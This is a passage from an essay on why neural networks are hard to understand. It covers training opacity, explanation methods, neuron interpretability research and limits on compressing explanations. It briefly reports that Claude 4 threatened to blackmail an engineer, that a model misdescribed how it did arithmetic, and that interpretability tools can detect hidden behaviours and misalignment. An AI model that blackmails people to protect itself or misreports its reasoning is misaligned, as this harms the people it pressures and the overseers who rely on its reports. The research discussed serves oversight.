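The order of training examples can change the finished model. Suppose a model has one weight, which starts at 0 and moves halfway towards each example. (Gradient descent does this if the error is the squared gap and the learning rate is 0.25.) If the examples are 2 and then 10, the weight moves to 1 and then to 5.5. If they are 10 and then 2, it moves to 5 and then to 3.5. A method that averaged the examples would give 6 in either order. Someone who has the data and the finished weight can work out which of the two examples came first. With millions of examples, there are too many possible orders to try, so nobody can reconstruct how training arrived at the weight without a record of the order. But this history makes no difference to how hard the finished model is to read. A random draw of starting weights could, by luck, produce the same network with no training, and that network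 would be just as hard to read.

Søgaard found no example in the literature of a small model that was inference-opaque, and he suggests as a bold hypothesis that there are none. The hallway-light networks fit this, since anyone can work out what their six weights do. He admits he hasn't proved that size is the only source of opacity. Size also may not always be enough to make a system opaque. Computing the millionth row of Rule 30 takes an enormous number of steps, but two sentences describe how the system produces it. A large system seems to be opaque only when people have no short description of what it does. Søgaard's argument partly allows for this, because it relies on the fact that many problems can't be solved using only a few factors.

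### What explanation methods can do

If size is the problem, making a network's values discrete or its formulas linear won't solve it. What helps is a smaller model that behaves like the large one. Søgaard compares this to summarising *The Lord of the Rings* on one page, and then on half a page. Each cut makes the summary quicker to read and less faithful to the book. The aim is to minimise

disagreement with the network + *λ* × size of the explanation

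where *λ* sets how much accuracy a person will give up for brevity. Suppose that ten rules disagree with a network on 20% of cases and a thousand rules disagree on 2%. If *λ* is 0.0001 per rule, the totals are 0.201 and 0.12, so the longer explanation is better. If *λ* is 0.001, they are 0.21 and 1.02, and the shorter one is better. No value of *λ* is correct for everyone. An engineer looking for a fault and a patient asking about a diagnosis will want different explanations of the same network.

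Existing methods tend to produce explanations that are too long or not faithful enough. Researchers have deleted 19 of every 20 weights from some networks with only a small loss of performance, but the same cut would still leave Olmo 3 with 1.6 billion weights. Saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an input that most influenced the output, are short but often unreliable.

Even a short explanation that matches the outputs can be wrong about how the system works. Journalists at ProPublica built a simple model that reproduced COMPAS's results and was biased against black defendants. Doboszewski and Elder report the objection that this didn't show that COMPAS was biased, because COMPAS might reach the same results in another way. The two hallway networks also gave the same outputs in every ordinary case but worked differently.

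To remove training-opacity, developers would need a full record of training, including the order of the data. They can keep one, but for Olmo 3 it would contain more than 20 quadrillion changes to weights. They could instead look for a formula that predicts the finished network's performance from a few facts about the data. Such a formula would be short enough to use, but it would leave out nearly everything that happened during training.

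Søgaard points out that human experts are opaque too. He imagines a doctor whose patients with sleep apnoea have all happened to have bushy eyebrows. When she diagnoses the condition in another man with bushy eyebrows, neither she nor the patient can check whether the eyebrows influenced her. An engineer could at least print out every step of a network's calculation. The comparison is a fair reply to anyone who would replace an opaque network with a supposedly transparent doctor, but the printout would still be hard to understand.

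### What the network has learned

Florian Boge divides opacity in another way. People may not know how a network changes as it learns, or they may not know what it has learned to use in the data. He argues that these are independent because researchers can investigate either one without the other. For example, without studying how a network's weights had changed, physicists in a 2018 experiment found out what it relied on to recognise traces of a hypothetical particle. They removed all information about the particle's mass from the data and checked how much worse the network did. For one version of the particle, the network could no longer distinguish the traces from the background. For another, it still could to some extent, until the team also removed information about the angles of the particles produced.

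They could do this because they already had the concepts of mass and angle. Boge is more worried about exploratory research, where a network trained without labels might detect something that no existing theory describes. Early experiments on the structure of atoms made sense only after physicists had developed quantum theory, with concepts that classical physics lacked. If a network responded to a similarly unfamiliar pattern, scientists could have a discovery that they lacked the concepts to explain.

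Humphreys came to a similar view in his late work, which *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (Ratti 2026) describes and criticises. Humphreys called the condition representational opacity. In most hand-built scientific models, a variable stands for something definite, such as air pressure. In a deep network, one feature may be spread over many units, each of which also helps to represent other features, and people often don't know how to work out what the units' activity refers to. In 2017 Alvarado and Humphreys asked, without answering, whether some of these representations might be permanently unknowable because they don't correspond to any familiar concept. Anthropic's Golden Gate Bridge feature shows that some representations correspond to familiar concepts, but not that all of them do.

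Ratti replies that representational opacity matters for some scientific aims and not for others. A biologist who wants to explain how a cancer develops needs to know which molecules do what, and in what order, and a large network may provide no way to find this out. But a biologist who wants to sort tumours into types can check the network's groups against clinical and laboratory measurements without knowing what its internal units represent. Ratti also warns that because networks are much better at sorting than at explaining, biologists who rely on them may come to care less about explanations.

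### Why training produced this network

Someone could understand how a finished network gives its answers and still not know why training produced that network rather than another. Stein and Raidl call this learning opacity. They use the term prediction opacity for not knowing why a network gives the answers it does. Learning opacity is broader than Søgaard's training-opacity because it covers surprising events during training as well as the origin of the weights. In one such event, called grokking, a network memorises its training examples and then, much later, suddenly begins to get new examples right.

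Developers have the learning algorithm, the data and the code, so lack of access can't explain why training is opaque to them. Stein and Raidl attribute the opacity to three properties that training shares with complex natural systems such as the weather. One is sensitive dependence on the starting state, which is also characteristic of chaos. They cite an experiment in which researchers drew a network's starting weights at random in two slightly different ways, and the error rate on new data differed by up to 12 percentage points. By comparison, the best error rate in a leading image-recognition contest fell by 13.7 points between 2012 and 2017. In another experiment, a network learned its task with one way of choosing the starting weights and failed to learn it with another. Stein and Raidl accept that people may disagree about whether such changes are small. The changes are much larger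 than the difference of one ten-billionth that was enough to ruin a forecast of the logistic map.

Another property is feedback. Suppose a network multiplies its input by *w*₁ and then by *w*₂, and should turn an input of 1 into an output of 1. Gradient descent corrects *w*₁ in proportion to *w*₂ times the gap between the output and the target, and *w*₂ in proportion to *w*₁ times the same gap. If *w*₁ is 0.1 and *w*₂ is 2, the correction to *w*₁ is 20 times as large. That ratio shrinks as *w*₁ grows, so each weight keeps changing how much gradient descent corrects the other.

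With billions of weights involved, researchers have struggled to find a usable theory of the whole process, so they rely on experiments instead. Stein and Raidl note that researchers may design tests that favour the result they hope for or leave their main concepts undefined, and that other teams have been unable to reproduce some of the findings.

The remaining property is context sensitivity, which here means dependence on the training data and its order. One team taught a network to recognise shapes by starting with squares, circles and equilateral triangles, then moving on to more varied shapes. The network's later accuracy on new images depended on when the team made the switch. In another case, researchers altered a single training image so slightly that nobody could see the difference. Training on the altered image changed the network's answers on 16 of 30 test images.

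Stein and Raidl conclude that learning opacity comes from the structure of training, not from a lack of access or the limits of human minds. They add that some of this opacity may be irreducible. They make a good case about access. Their claim about human minds is harder to accept, because one of their own standards for understanding is whether a researcher can anticipate the rough course of training without calculating it exactly. What a researcher can anticipate depends partly on their mind, as Humphreys' definition would lead us to expect.

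We can also know coarser facts about a process whose details are sensitive to small changes. OpenAI's engineers forecast GPT-4's final loss without knowing the final value of any weight. Stein and Raidl themselves suggest that finding the right coarse description may be a promising approach.

### Learning about the world from an opaque model

Scientists already use networks they don't understand to study earthquakes, cancer and the brain. Sullivan (2022), in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, argues that a model's opacity isn't the main obstacle to learning about the world from it. Her example is a model of segregation that the economist Thomas Schelling published in 1971. He placed two kinds of coin on a checkerboard and moved any coin if more than 70% of its neighbours were of the other kind. The board became segregated, even though a coin could stay where most of its neighbours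 were of the other kind.

A sociologist can learn from Schelling's model without knowing which coin moved when, or whether he used a computer. In 1971 the model lacked evidence that real people move house for the reason it assumes. Sullivan calls such a gap "link uncertainty" and holds that it limits understanding more than opacity does. But Schelling's model is an easier case than a neural network, because people know its rule and lack only the details of its execution, whereas they don't know the rule a neural network follows.

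In *Digging deeper with deep learning?*, Beisbart considers that harder case. In 2021 researchers trained 32 networks to forecast the weather using almost no scientific knowledge of it, and the forecasts were only slightly worse than those of a leading conventional model. Suppose the networks correctly forecast a cold spell. To understand why the cold spell happened, a scientist needs an explanation, a good reason to accept it and the ability to reason with it. The networks might contain an explanation, but the scientist can't tell whether they do. Beisbart compares the scientist to someone who trusts that a friend knows where the party is but doesn't personally know.

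In an apparent counterexample, researchers trained a network on the orbits of the planets and recovered Newton's law of gravitation from it. Beisbart replies that this is "explanation in, explanation out," because the researchers had built two of Newton's other laws into the network.

Eamon Duede argues that a network can help scientists discover an explanation without supplying or justifying it. For example, mathematicians suspected that the geometric and algebraic properties of knots were connected. They trained a network to predict an algebraic property, the signature, from the geometric ones, and it was right about 78% of the time. They then worked out which geometric properties mattered most to its predictions, used these to form a conjecture, corrected it when they found counterexamples, and proved the result. The proof doesn't rely on the network, so people can check the proof without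 understanding the network.

Duede's other case is about predicting where aftershocks occur. Given one place that had an aftershock and one that didn't, the best existing theory ranked the place with the aftershock higher 58% of the time, and a network did so 85% of the time. The researchers searched known physical quantities and found three that accounted for nearly all the variation in the network's predictions. Geophysicists hadn't thought any of the three were relevant. Beisbart doesn't dispute that networks can be useful in this way. He objects only to the idea that a correct prediction from a network is enough for a scientist to understand the event.

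Scientists sometimes have to rely on the output of an opaque method. Doboszewski and Elder argue that scientists can reasonably trust such a method if other methods provide independent checks on its results. People trusted microscopes before they understood the optics. But scientists can learn from a reliable instrument that something is true without learning why.

The philosopher Mazviita Chirimuuta thinks that neuroscientists face a trade-off between accurate models and models that help them understand the brain. Even if they could write out the equations inside a trained network, there would be too many terms for anyone to see what changing one would do. In *Don't Fear the Bogeyman*, Crook and Kästner reply that understanding a model is different from using it to understand something else. They imagine a behaviour that depends on five factors. Bob predicts it with a two-factor model he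 understands perfectly. Alice uses a five-factor model, makes mistakes in the arithmetic and always forgets the fifth factor, but her predictions are still better than Bob's. Crook and Kästner conclude that, other things being equal, she understands the behaviour better.

The example shows only that Alice predicts better, and Halley could predict deaths without understanding them. Crook and Kästner have better evidence in a study of working memory. Researchers trained some networks whose connections briefly changed strength after use, and others whose connections didn't. The networks with changeable connections coped better when some connections were lost, and their activity was more like that of the prefrontal cortex in primates. This gave neuroscientists a reason to think that such changes help real brains hold things in memory, even though much about the networks remained opaque.

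In all these cases scientists use the network to study something else, and they can then test what they learn against knots, earthquakes or brains. But someone who asks why Claude 4 threatened to blackmail an engineer is asking about the network itself. The model is then the phenomenon to be understood, so researchers have to find the explanation inside it.

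## Are the tools the obstacle? What can be read inside a network

To explain a network from the inside, researchers need parts they can study one at a time. Neurons, the hidden units between a network's input and output, are the obvious candidates because their activity is easy to record. By 2023, much of mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to work out a network's algorithms from its internals, had given up on interpreting single neurons. In late 2026, several groups argued that this was a mistake and that most neurons in current language models can be interpreted. If they are right, networks seemed mysterious partly because of the tools used to study them.

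### The neuron for cats and cars

The best-known evidence against interpreting networks one neuron at a time came from image recognition. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* describes a neuron that responded to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. When it is active, a person can't tell from its value alone whether the picture shows a cat or a car. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic because it seems to have several unrelated meanings.

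The leading explanation was superposition, the hypothesis that networks use the same neurons to represent unrelated concepts because they have fewer neurons than concepts to represent. A network with 1,000 neurons could represent only 1,000 concepts if each neuron stood for one, but far more if each concept had its own combination of neurons.

Suppose a network has four neurons, each either on (1) or off (0), and every concept corresponds to a pair of them. Neurons 1 and 2 stand for "cat", 1 and 3 for "car", and 2 and 4 for "dice". Four neurons can represent six concepts this way, and 1,000 neurons could represent 499,500. A unit in the next layer can detect a cat by adding neurons 1 and 2 and passing on any amount above 1. Neuron 1 is on for both cats and cars, so it would confuse anyone who studied it alone. Concepts can also interfere with each other. A photograph of a car with dice hanging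 from the mirror turns on all four neurons, and the next layer wrongly detects a cat. This seldom matters if most concepts are absent from most pictures.

Two measurements from 2023 suggested that single neurons are very hard to interpret in language models too. Nick Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, recounts both. Anthropic's researchers scored the neurons of a small, one-layer model on a scale up to 14. The median score was 0, meaning that the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about the neuron. At OpenAI, in a project Cammarata had started, GPT-4 wrote short explanations of the neurons in GPT-2, a language model from 2019. According to *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, the explanations accounted for more than half of the variation in a neuron's activity for only 5,203 of about 307,000 neurons, or 1.7%. The same post describes superposition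 as one explanation for polysemantic neurons, so there may be others.

Researchers responded by training a second network to translate the first one's activity into features. It has to rebuild that activity from a list of features much longer than the list of neurons, with only a few features active at once. In the four-neuron example, it would translate "neurons 1 and 2 are on" into "cat". Anthropic found its Golden Gate Bridge feature this way.

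### How one model adds 36 and 59

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) used 30 million such features to trace how Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models, produced particular answers. For each prompt, they drew a graph of how features influenced one another and led to the output. They then suppressed or swapped features in the original model to see whether the answer changed as the graph implied.

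For 36 + 59, the graph had two main paths. One estimated the size of the answer. A feature for adding something near 57 fed into one for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60, which fed into one for a sum near 92. The other path used only the last digits. A feature for adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9 fed into one for a sum ending in 5. Together the paths gave 95, the only number within five of 92 that ends in 5.

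For this sum, the tracing supplied the missing algorithm, which is Marr's middle level. Like many people, the model has memorised the addition table for one-digit numbers, but it combines the table with an estimate instead of carrying. This implies that if the estimate is off by more than five, the answer should be wrong by ten, giving 85 or 105. A child who forgets to carry would also get 85, but that mistake would be a poor explanation for 105.

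When the researchers asked the model how it had got 95, it wrote that it had added the ones to get 15, carried the 1 and then added the tens. They traced how the model produced 95 in this longer exchange too, and found the same features as before, with no carrying. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training data, and learned to do sums separately. The finding is a reason to doubt a model's own account of its actions, but a weaker reason to doubt reasoning that a model writes out before it answers, because the model reads that text back and can use it.

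The last-digit feature was also active in surprising places, including tables of astronomical measurements and a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal dates from about 1960, so the year of a volume is 1959 plus its number, and the feature helped the model predict "1995". When the researchers swapped it for the feature that adds 9 and 9, the prediction changed to 1998. Someone who saw only the texts that activated this feature might have found it as incoherent as the neuron for cats and cars.

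The method also partly explained how a model produces the lines of a poem, which had puzzled Gyges. Lindsey and colleagues gave Haiku a first line ending in "grab it" and found that features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active before the model began the second line, which ended in "rabbit". When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model wrote a line ending in "habit". Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that the researchers had set out to show that the model didn't plan its rhymes. They found planned words in about half the poems they examined.

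Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose their published examples from these successes. Even in those examples, they captured only a small part of what the model was doing. The 30 million features reproduce the original model's activity imperfectly, and the method takes the model's attention patterns as given without explaining them. Anthropic estimated that a person needed a few hours to understand the graph for a prompt of a few dozen words. The other three quarters of the prompts may have failed because the features represented the model's activity poorly, or because the model's own computation was tangled. Researchers could not tell which without a way to study the network directly.

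### Back to the neurons

Translating neurons into features may have been unnecessary. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that tracing a computation through a model's own neurons required no more parts than tracing it through the features of a separately trained network.

Cammarata made a much broader claim on 15 October 2026. He had helped produce the evidence for superposition. In 2019, he and Chris Olah found a circuit in which information about cars seemed to spread into unrelated dog neurons. They took this to mean that the network was storing the car information where later neurons could recover it. Cammarata now says that no later neuron recovers it, and that he knows of no other published circuit with the right structure.

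Cammarata blames much of the difficulty of interpreting InceptionV1, an image network, on its design. Researchers could make sense of almost none of the neurons in its last layer. He improved the architecture and retrained the network at the same size on the same data, and he now considers 99–100% of the neurons in that layer easy to interpret. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the small versions covered broader concepts, such as cars in general, while large versions had separate neurons for particular kinds of car. Superposition implies that the small versions should instead have packed more unrelated concepts into each neuron.

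In language models, Cammarata counts a neuron's strong positive and strong negative activity as two "poles", since each can have its own meaning. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model with 32 billion weights, he estimates that about 90% of the poles have one main job, another 7% have two related jobs, and some 2–4% are not yet understood. According to Cammarata, many neurons that seem to do unrelated things have grown outwards from one meaning. For example, a neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

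Poor tools can make a neuron seem to respond to more unrelated things than it does. One neuron for the Titanic appeared to have several such functions, but often it was detecting that the word "boat" was about to come. The tool missed this because it analyzed only the preceding text. Cammarata acknowledges that his percentages depend on how weak an activation has to be before he ignores it, and on what he counts as one thing. He kept the figures partly because early readers felt lost without them.

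IBTimes UK reports that Neel Nanda objected within days that the claim stretches "readable" too far. In an earlier interview with the podcaster Robert Wiblin, Nanda said that networks are "only kind of a black box", because people know exactly what happens mathematically but "just don't know what it means". That distinction is a useful standard for judging Cammarata's claim. A label such as "Titanic" gives part of a neuron's meaning, and how much depends on what somebody can do with the label.

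Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), who include Cammarata and also work at Goodfire, tried to find out in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a model that routes each token to only a few of its many groups of neurons, called experts. In each layer they kept the 320 most active of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts and set the rest to zero. The loss rose by only 2.9%. Much of the weak activity that had made neurons look chaotic therefore does little, so Cammarata has some justification for ignoring it.

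A rise this small in the average loss could still hide damage to a rarely used ability, such as adding numbers, though Tigges and colleagues describe the effects on the model's abilities as modest.

They also had AI agents experiment on neurons and describe them in ordinary language. Given only a description, another model could distinguish passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. This task is easier than it sounds, because even a description as vague as "American places" would separate passages about Colorado from random text, without showing whether the neuron also responds to Utah.

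Two harder tests are more persuasive. In the first, the researchers switched a neuron off, which damages the model's predictions, and tried to repair the damage with activity that a model had guessed, token by token, from the neuron's description. Where the neuron was strongly active, the guesses repaired 73% of the damage that this method could have repaired. In the second, a model used the descriptions to write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. Descriptions that only summarised known examples would be unlikely to make this possible.

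Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what a neuron contributes to the output as well as what activates it. One neuron in a Llama model with 8 billion weights is active for both the password-cracking program John the Ripper and John, the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases it contributes "John" to the output, a word that doesn't appear in the automatic description of when the neuron activates. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or less of the cases they sampled. They also found that a model's knowledge of a fact is usually spread over many neurons, but that most of these represent something related to the fact.

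### More neurons than anyone can read

Tigges and colleagues' measurement of how few neurons matter came from a single model. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, repeated it on 23 open models with between 270 million and 35 billion weights. The question was how many neurons a model must keep on each token if its loss may rise by no more than 2.9%. Larger models needed a smaller share. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model has 36 times as many neurons, so the number that it needed rose about twentyfold. The number also rose in the three other families that inneratom-ai compared:

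| Family | Weights, smallest to largest model | Neurons needed per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 billion to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1 billion to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2 billion to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 |

Even if every neuron in the largest Gemma 3 model had a perfect one-line description, a person would need more than three days, at one line per second, to read the descriptions of the neurons behind a single token. Better descriptions would not shorten the list, although a computer could search it.

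inneratom-ai also found that the figure of 320 in 4,096 leaves out an expert that the model uses on every token. With that expert included, the same rule keeps about 18% of the active neurons, not 7.8%. Routing may flatter the neurons in another way as well. A neuron that only ever receives computer code can't respond to anything else, however little it discriminates. In two models that use experts, much of the apparent tidiness did come from this sorting, but inneratom-ai hasn't yet checked the model that Tigges and colleagues studied.

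The 1.7% figure from 2023 and the 90% figure from 2026 measure different things, so the increase doesn't show how much the tools improved. OpenAI's project scored how well a short explanation predicted a neuron's activity across its whole range, while Cammarata judged whether strong activity had one main function. *Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity* lists several standards that researchers use to decide whether a neuron has a single meaning, such as whether it responds to a coherent set of inputs, has a short description, or plays one causal role. A neuron can meet one standard and fail another. For example, the "John" neuron does badly on responding to coherent inputs but well on playing one causal role.

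The networks changed too. GPT-2 is much older than Qwen3, and Cammarata partly credits newer architectures for readable neurons. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* presents evidence that neurons are a poor way to describe AlexNet, an image network from 2012, and that combinations of neurons do better. Running the 2026 methods on GPT-2 would help show how much of the improvement is due to the tools.

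The new evidence also does not rule out superposition altogether. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects little of it in neurons, because interference between concepts would create too much noise, but expects something like it in the residual stream, the running list of numbers to which each layer of a transformer adds its results. Every layer shares this list, so the need to compress is much greater there. If that is right, researchers could read what each neuron adds and still have trouble reading the total.

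### Reading the parts and explaining the whole

Describing each neuron in a network doesn't by itself explain how the neurons together get the right answer, or why they sometimes don't. This is clear in *AlgZoo*, a collection of networks with between 8 and 1,408 weights. The Alignment Research Center, which works on the theory of AI safety, published it in January 2026. One family of these networks takes in a list of numbers one at a time and must output the position of the second-largest.

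With only two numbers, the second-largest is simply the smaller one, and two hidden units, A and B, are enough. The center's researchers built a perfect version by hand. Both units start at 0, and for each new number *x* they change like this:

new A = *B* − *A* + *x*, or 0 if that is negative

new B = *A* − *B* − *x*, or 0 if that is negative

If the numbers are 3 and then 5, units A and B become 3 and 0, then 2 and 0. If the numbers are 5 and then 3, A and B become 5 and 0, then 0 and 2. At the end, A holds how much the second number exceeds the first, and B holds how much the first exceeds the second. This is the "comparing" network from the hallway light, reached in a different way.

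Gradient descent found almost the same solution in a network with 10 weights. Where the network compares the two numbers most closely, it weights them slightly unequally, by about one part in 2,000, so it makes mistakes when they are nearly equal. The researchers calculated from the weights alone that it should be wrong about once in 13,000 tries, very close to the rate they measured. Estimating the rate that accurately by running the network would have taken tens of thousands of runs.

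The center uses this sort of calculation to test explanations. Anyone who claims to understand a network should be able to estimate its accuracy from its structure at least as precisely as they could by running it on random inputs, using the same amount of computing. The researchers roughly managed this for a network with 32 weights, which finds the second-largest of three numbers and is right 98.5% of the time. They think they more or less fully understand this network.

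They had no such success with a network of 432 weights that handles ten numbers and is right 95.3% of the time. They could read parts of it. One of its 16 hidden neurons holds roughly the largest number so far, leaving out the latest, and another holds the amount by which the latest number exceeds that maximum. The researchers worked out approximately what five of the neurons do, and they used the idea to build their own network, with 22 hidden neurons, that is right 99% of the time. But most of the other 11 neurons have dense connections to one another, and the researchers couldn't match them to anything in the network they had built. They also couldn't calculate the original network's accuracy from its weights, though anyone can measure it to within about 0.2 percentage points by running the network on 10,000 random lists.

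The researchers had checked the smallest network by dividing its possible inputs into six regions and examining each one. The number of regions can grow exponentially as a network gets deeper, so examining them all soon becomes infeasible. Kimi K3 has about 6.5 billion times as many weights as the network they failed on.

This result counts against Søgaard's bold hypothesis that no small model is opaque to experts who inspect it, since 432 weights would fit on one page. It may not refute the hypothesis, because the center's test of understanding is stricter than Søgaard's. Physiologists can explain how a heart pumps without being able to calculate from its anatomy how often it will fail, and few people would say that physiologists don't understand hearts. But a plausible explanation isn't enough to pass the stricter test. The researchers had a good explanation of the 432-weight network, and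 only the failed calculation showed how much it left out.

### Predicting neurons and predicting behaviour

Tigges and colleagues can predict quite well when a neuron will be active, but developers want to know what the whole model will do, especially in situations that nobody has tested. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026), a reply to the Goodfire research, argues that a theory should be judged by its predictions in such situations rather than by how well it explains familiar text. The post proposes trying the methods on gibberish, on prompts designed to defeat safety training and on patterns that the model must learn from the prompt itself. It also suggests that an explanation should, at a minimum, be more informative than reading the prompt. For example, we learn little from finding that a neuron for explosives is active when a user has asked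 how to make a bomb.

Some findings about a network's internals can help predict where it will make mistakes. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, Anthropic's researchers found a circuit that makes the model decline to answer questions by default. Features for familiar names suppress this circuit, so the model answers questions about the basketball player Michael Jordan but declines questions about Michael Batkin, an unfamiliar name. When the researchers artificially switched on the features for familiar names, the model answered fairly consistently that Batkin plays chess. This suggests that, even without interference, the model will invent facts about people when it recognises their names but has little other information about them. The researchers found that such mistakes do happen. A table of past errors could show how often the model invents facts, but it wouldn't by itself show that the model is likely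 to do so about these people.

Reading neurons has a more modest record in everyday monitoring. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, picked out neurons by what activates them and what they contribute, then used them to detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than a search for keywords or similar passages, but usually worse than programs trained on labelled examples, which need no account of what any neuron means. Amplifying the chosen neurons changed a model's behaviour about as effectively as methods that require training.

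Neurons were more useful for finding things that ordinary tests can miss. They helped an auditor discover behaviours that researchers had hidden in fine-tuned models. Shone and Dunlap also examined "unlearning", which is training meant to make a model forget dangerous knowledge, in this case about cyberattacks. Most of the methods they tested seemed to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. Looking inside the model therefore gives reason to worry that another prompt or a little more training might bring the knowledge back, even if poor exam results make the model seem harmless. OpenAI's toxic persona feature is useful for the same reason, because it sometimes revealed misalignment before the model's answers did.

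Jones and colleagues forecast rare harmful answers by extrapolating from the worst ones on record. The Alignment Research Center hopes eventually to estimate the probability of a catastrophic failure without any example of it. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (Winer, 2026) describes a plan to derive this estimate from the algorithm that the model has learned. Developers would then train the model to lower the estimate.

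So far the center can do this kind of calculation only in much simpler cases. Hilton (2026), in *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, reports a way to estimate a plain layered network's average output from its weights, without running the network. For networks with wide layers, the estimates are more accurate than an average over sample runs. But these networks are untrained, with random weights, and Hilton expects trained ones to be much harder.

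The plan relies on a conjecture that, given suitable hints about a network's structure, a calculation of this kind can always do at least as well as sampling. The researchers had hoped for a stronger version, in which the calculation can always beat sampling by a certain margin. *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators* (Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues, 4 December 2026) reported that an internal OpenAI model had found a counterexample to the stronger version. The counterexample does not refute the weaker version, and the 432-weight network is still a good test case for it.

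## Could a network be beyond human understanding?

The researchers who failed to explain a network of 432 weights could read every weight, and a later team with better methods may succeed. Mysterianism is the view that humans can never answer some questions because the answers are beyond the human mind. Philosophers developed it to explain why science has gone so long without explaining consciousness. Anyone who says that people can never understand AI needs an argument at least as good as theirs.

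### Mysteries and closed minds

In the 1970s the linguist Noam Chomsky divided unanswered questions into problems and mysteries. A problem is a question that people know how to approach, even if nobody has solved it. A mystery is one on which they have made no headway, perhaps because the human mind is incapable of answering it. A rat can learn its way through many mazes, but not one where it must turn right at every prime-numbered junction and left at the rest. Chomsky reasoned that human beings are animals too, so some questions are presumably beyond them as well.

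In 1989 the philosopher Colin McGinn turned this into an argument about consciousness. He called a kind of mind "cognitively closed" to a property if its ways of forming concepts could never let it grasp that property. McGinn thought that some property of the brain produces consciousness. People can observe cells and chemicals in a brain but not feelings, which they know through introspection, and introspection doesn't reveal the brain's cells. He concluded that no human faculty can reach the property that connects the brain to feelings. He didn't consider the property supernatural, and he thought a different kind of mind might find it simple, because closure, like Humphreys' essential opacity, depends on the kind of knower as well as the thing to be known.

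Daniel Dennett, another philosopher, objected to the comparison with animals. A monkey can't understand even the questions about electrons, whereas people understand the question about consciousness well enough to be baffled by it. This is some evidence, though no guarantee, that they could also understand the answer.

McGinn's argument doesn't carry over to neural networks, because it depends on a gap between two ways of knowing. People want to explain a network's outputs using its weights and activity. All of these are numbers that anyone with access can print, and every step of the calculation connecting them is known. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Kola Ayonrinde and Louis Jaburi compare the researcher to a physicist who knows every fundamental law and can see and move each atom at will. The gap would return if someone asked whether the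 network has feelings, but that is a different question from how it adds 36 and 59. Guest and colleagues call it mysticism to extend mysterianism to machines, and they are right when the question is how a network produces its outputs.

Chomsky's example of a rat in a maze shows that complete access doesn't rule out a mystery. The rat can walk down every corridor and inspect every junction, and it still can't learn the rule, because it lacks the concept of a prime number. But the example gives no reason to think that people are in the same position with neural networks. Anyone arguing that they are would have to explain why people couldn't understand a network. Its explanation might be too long, its concepts might be too strange, or the explanation might take too much computation to find.

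### Explanations as long as the network

Gyges predicted that if a network wasted nothing, its only correct explanation would be the network itself, so that "the map and the territory are the same size." Mathematicians have a precise version of this idea. Take all the possible files of *n* bits, of which there are 2^*n*. Anyone who wants to shorten one of them by more than *k* bits needs a description of fewer than *n* − *k* bits that reproduces it. The number of such descriptions is

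1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2^(*n*−*k*−1) = 2^(*n*−*k*) − 1

Each description reproduces at most one file, so fewer than one file in 2^*k* can be shortened by more than *k* bits. For example, fewer than one in a million can be shortened by more than 20 bits, the length of two and a half characters of ordinary text. Almost all files are therefore incompressible or nearly so. If a network's weights were like a typical file, nobody could describe them much more briefly than by listing them.

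Trained weights differ from a typical file because a network that generalises must contain some structure, which a shorter description can exploit. Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that recording an ideal pendulum's position over time takes only a formula and the starting state, because the motion is regular. The world is full of regularities, and training data reflects them. A network can do well on new data only to the extent that it has learned some of them. A network trained on randomised data may memorise it but never learns to generalise, since there is no pattern to learn.

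This is a good reply to the claim that there is no shorter explanation, but a shorter explanation may still be very long. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, and a version a thousand times shorter would still take 89 years to read at one number per second.

Something can be incompressible and still be easy to understand. Nobody can shorten a directory of a million random phone numbers by much, but everyone understands how a directory works. Much of what a language model stores may be like this, since nobody can work out footballers' birthdays from a general rule. A network would be much harder to understand if it used a long procedure in which every step matters and none follows from a general idea. The 11 tangled neurons in the 432-weight network could be a small example, or they could have a simple explanation that nobody has found.

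It would be hard to prove that a network has no short explanation. In the 1970s the mathematician Gregory Chaitin showed that for any fixed set of sound axioms, there is a limit above which the axioms can't be used to prove that a particular file needs a description of a given length. If there were no limit, a short program could search through all possible proofs until it found one showing that some file needs a description of more than a billion bits, and then print that file. But the program would itself be a description of the file, and would be far shorter than a billion bits. So although nearly all long files are incompressible, the axioms can't be used to prove this of any particular file longer than the limit. It is easier to prove that a network has a short explanation, because finding one is enough.

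A short description may also be useless as an explanation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi doubt that a zip file is generally easier to understand than the original. A more extreme example is AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself, without any human games. If its engineers had fixed all the random numbers, anyone with a big enough computer could regenerate every weight from the rules of chess and the training program. The rules and the program would then be a very short description of the network in the mathematician's sense, but they wouldn't help anyone understand why AlphaZero chooses a particular move.

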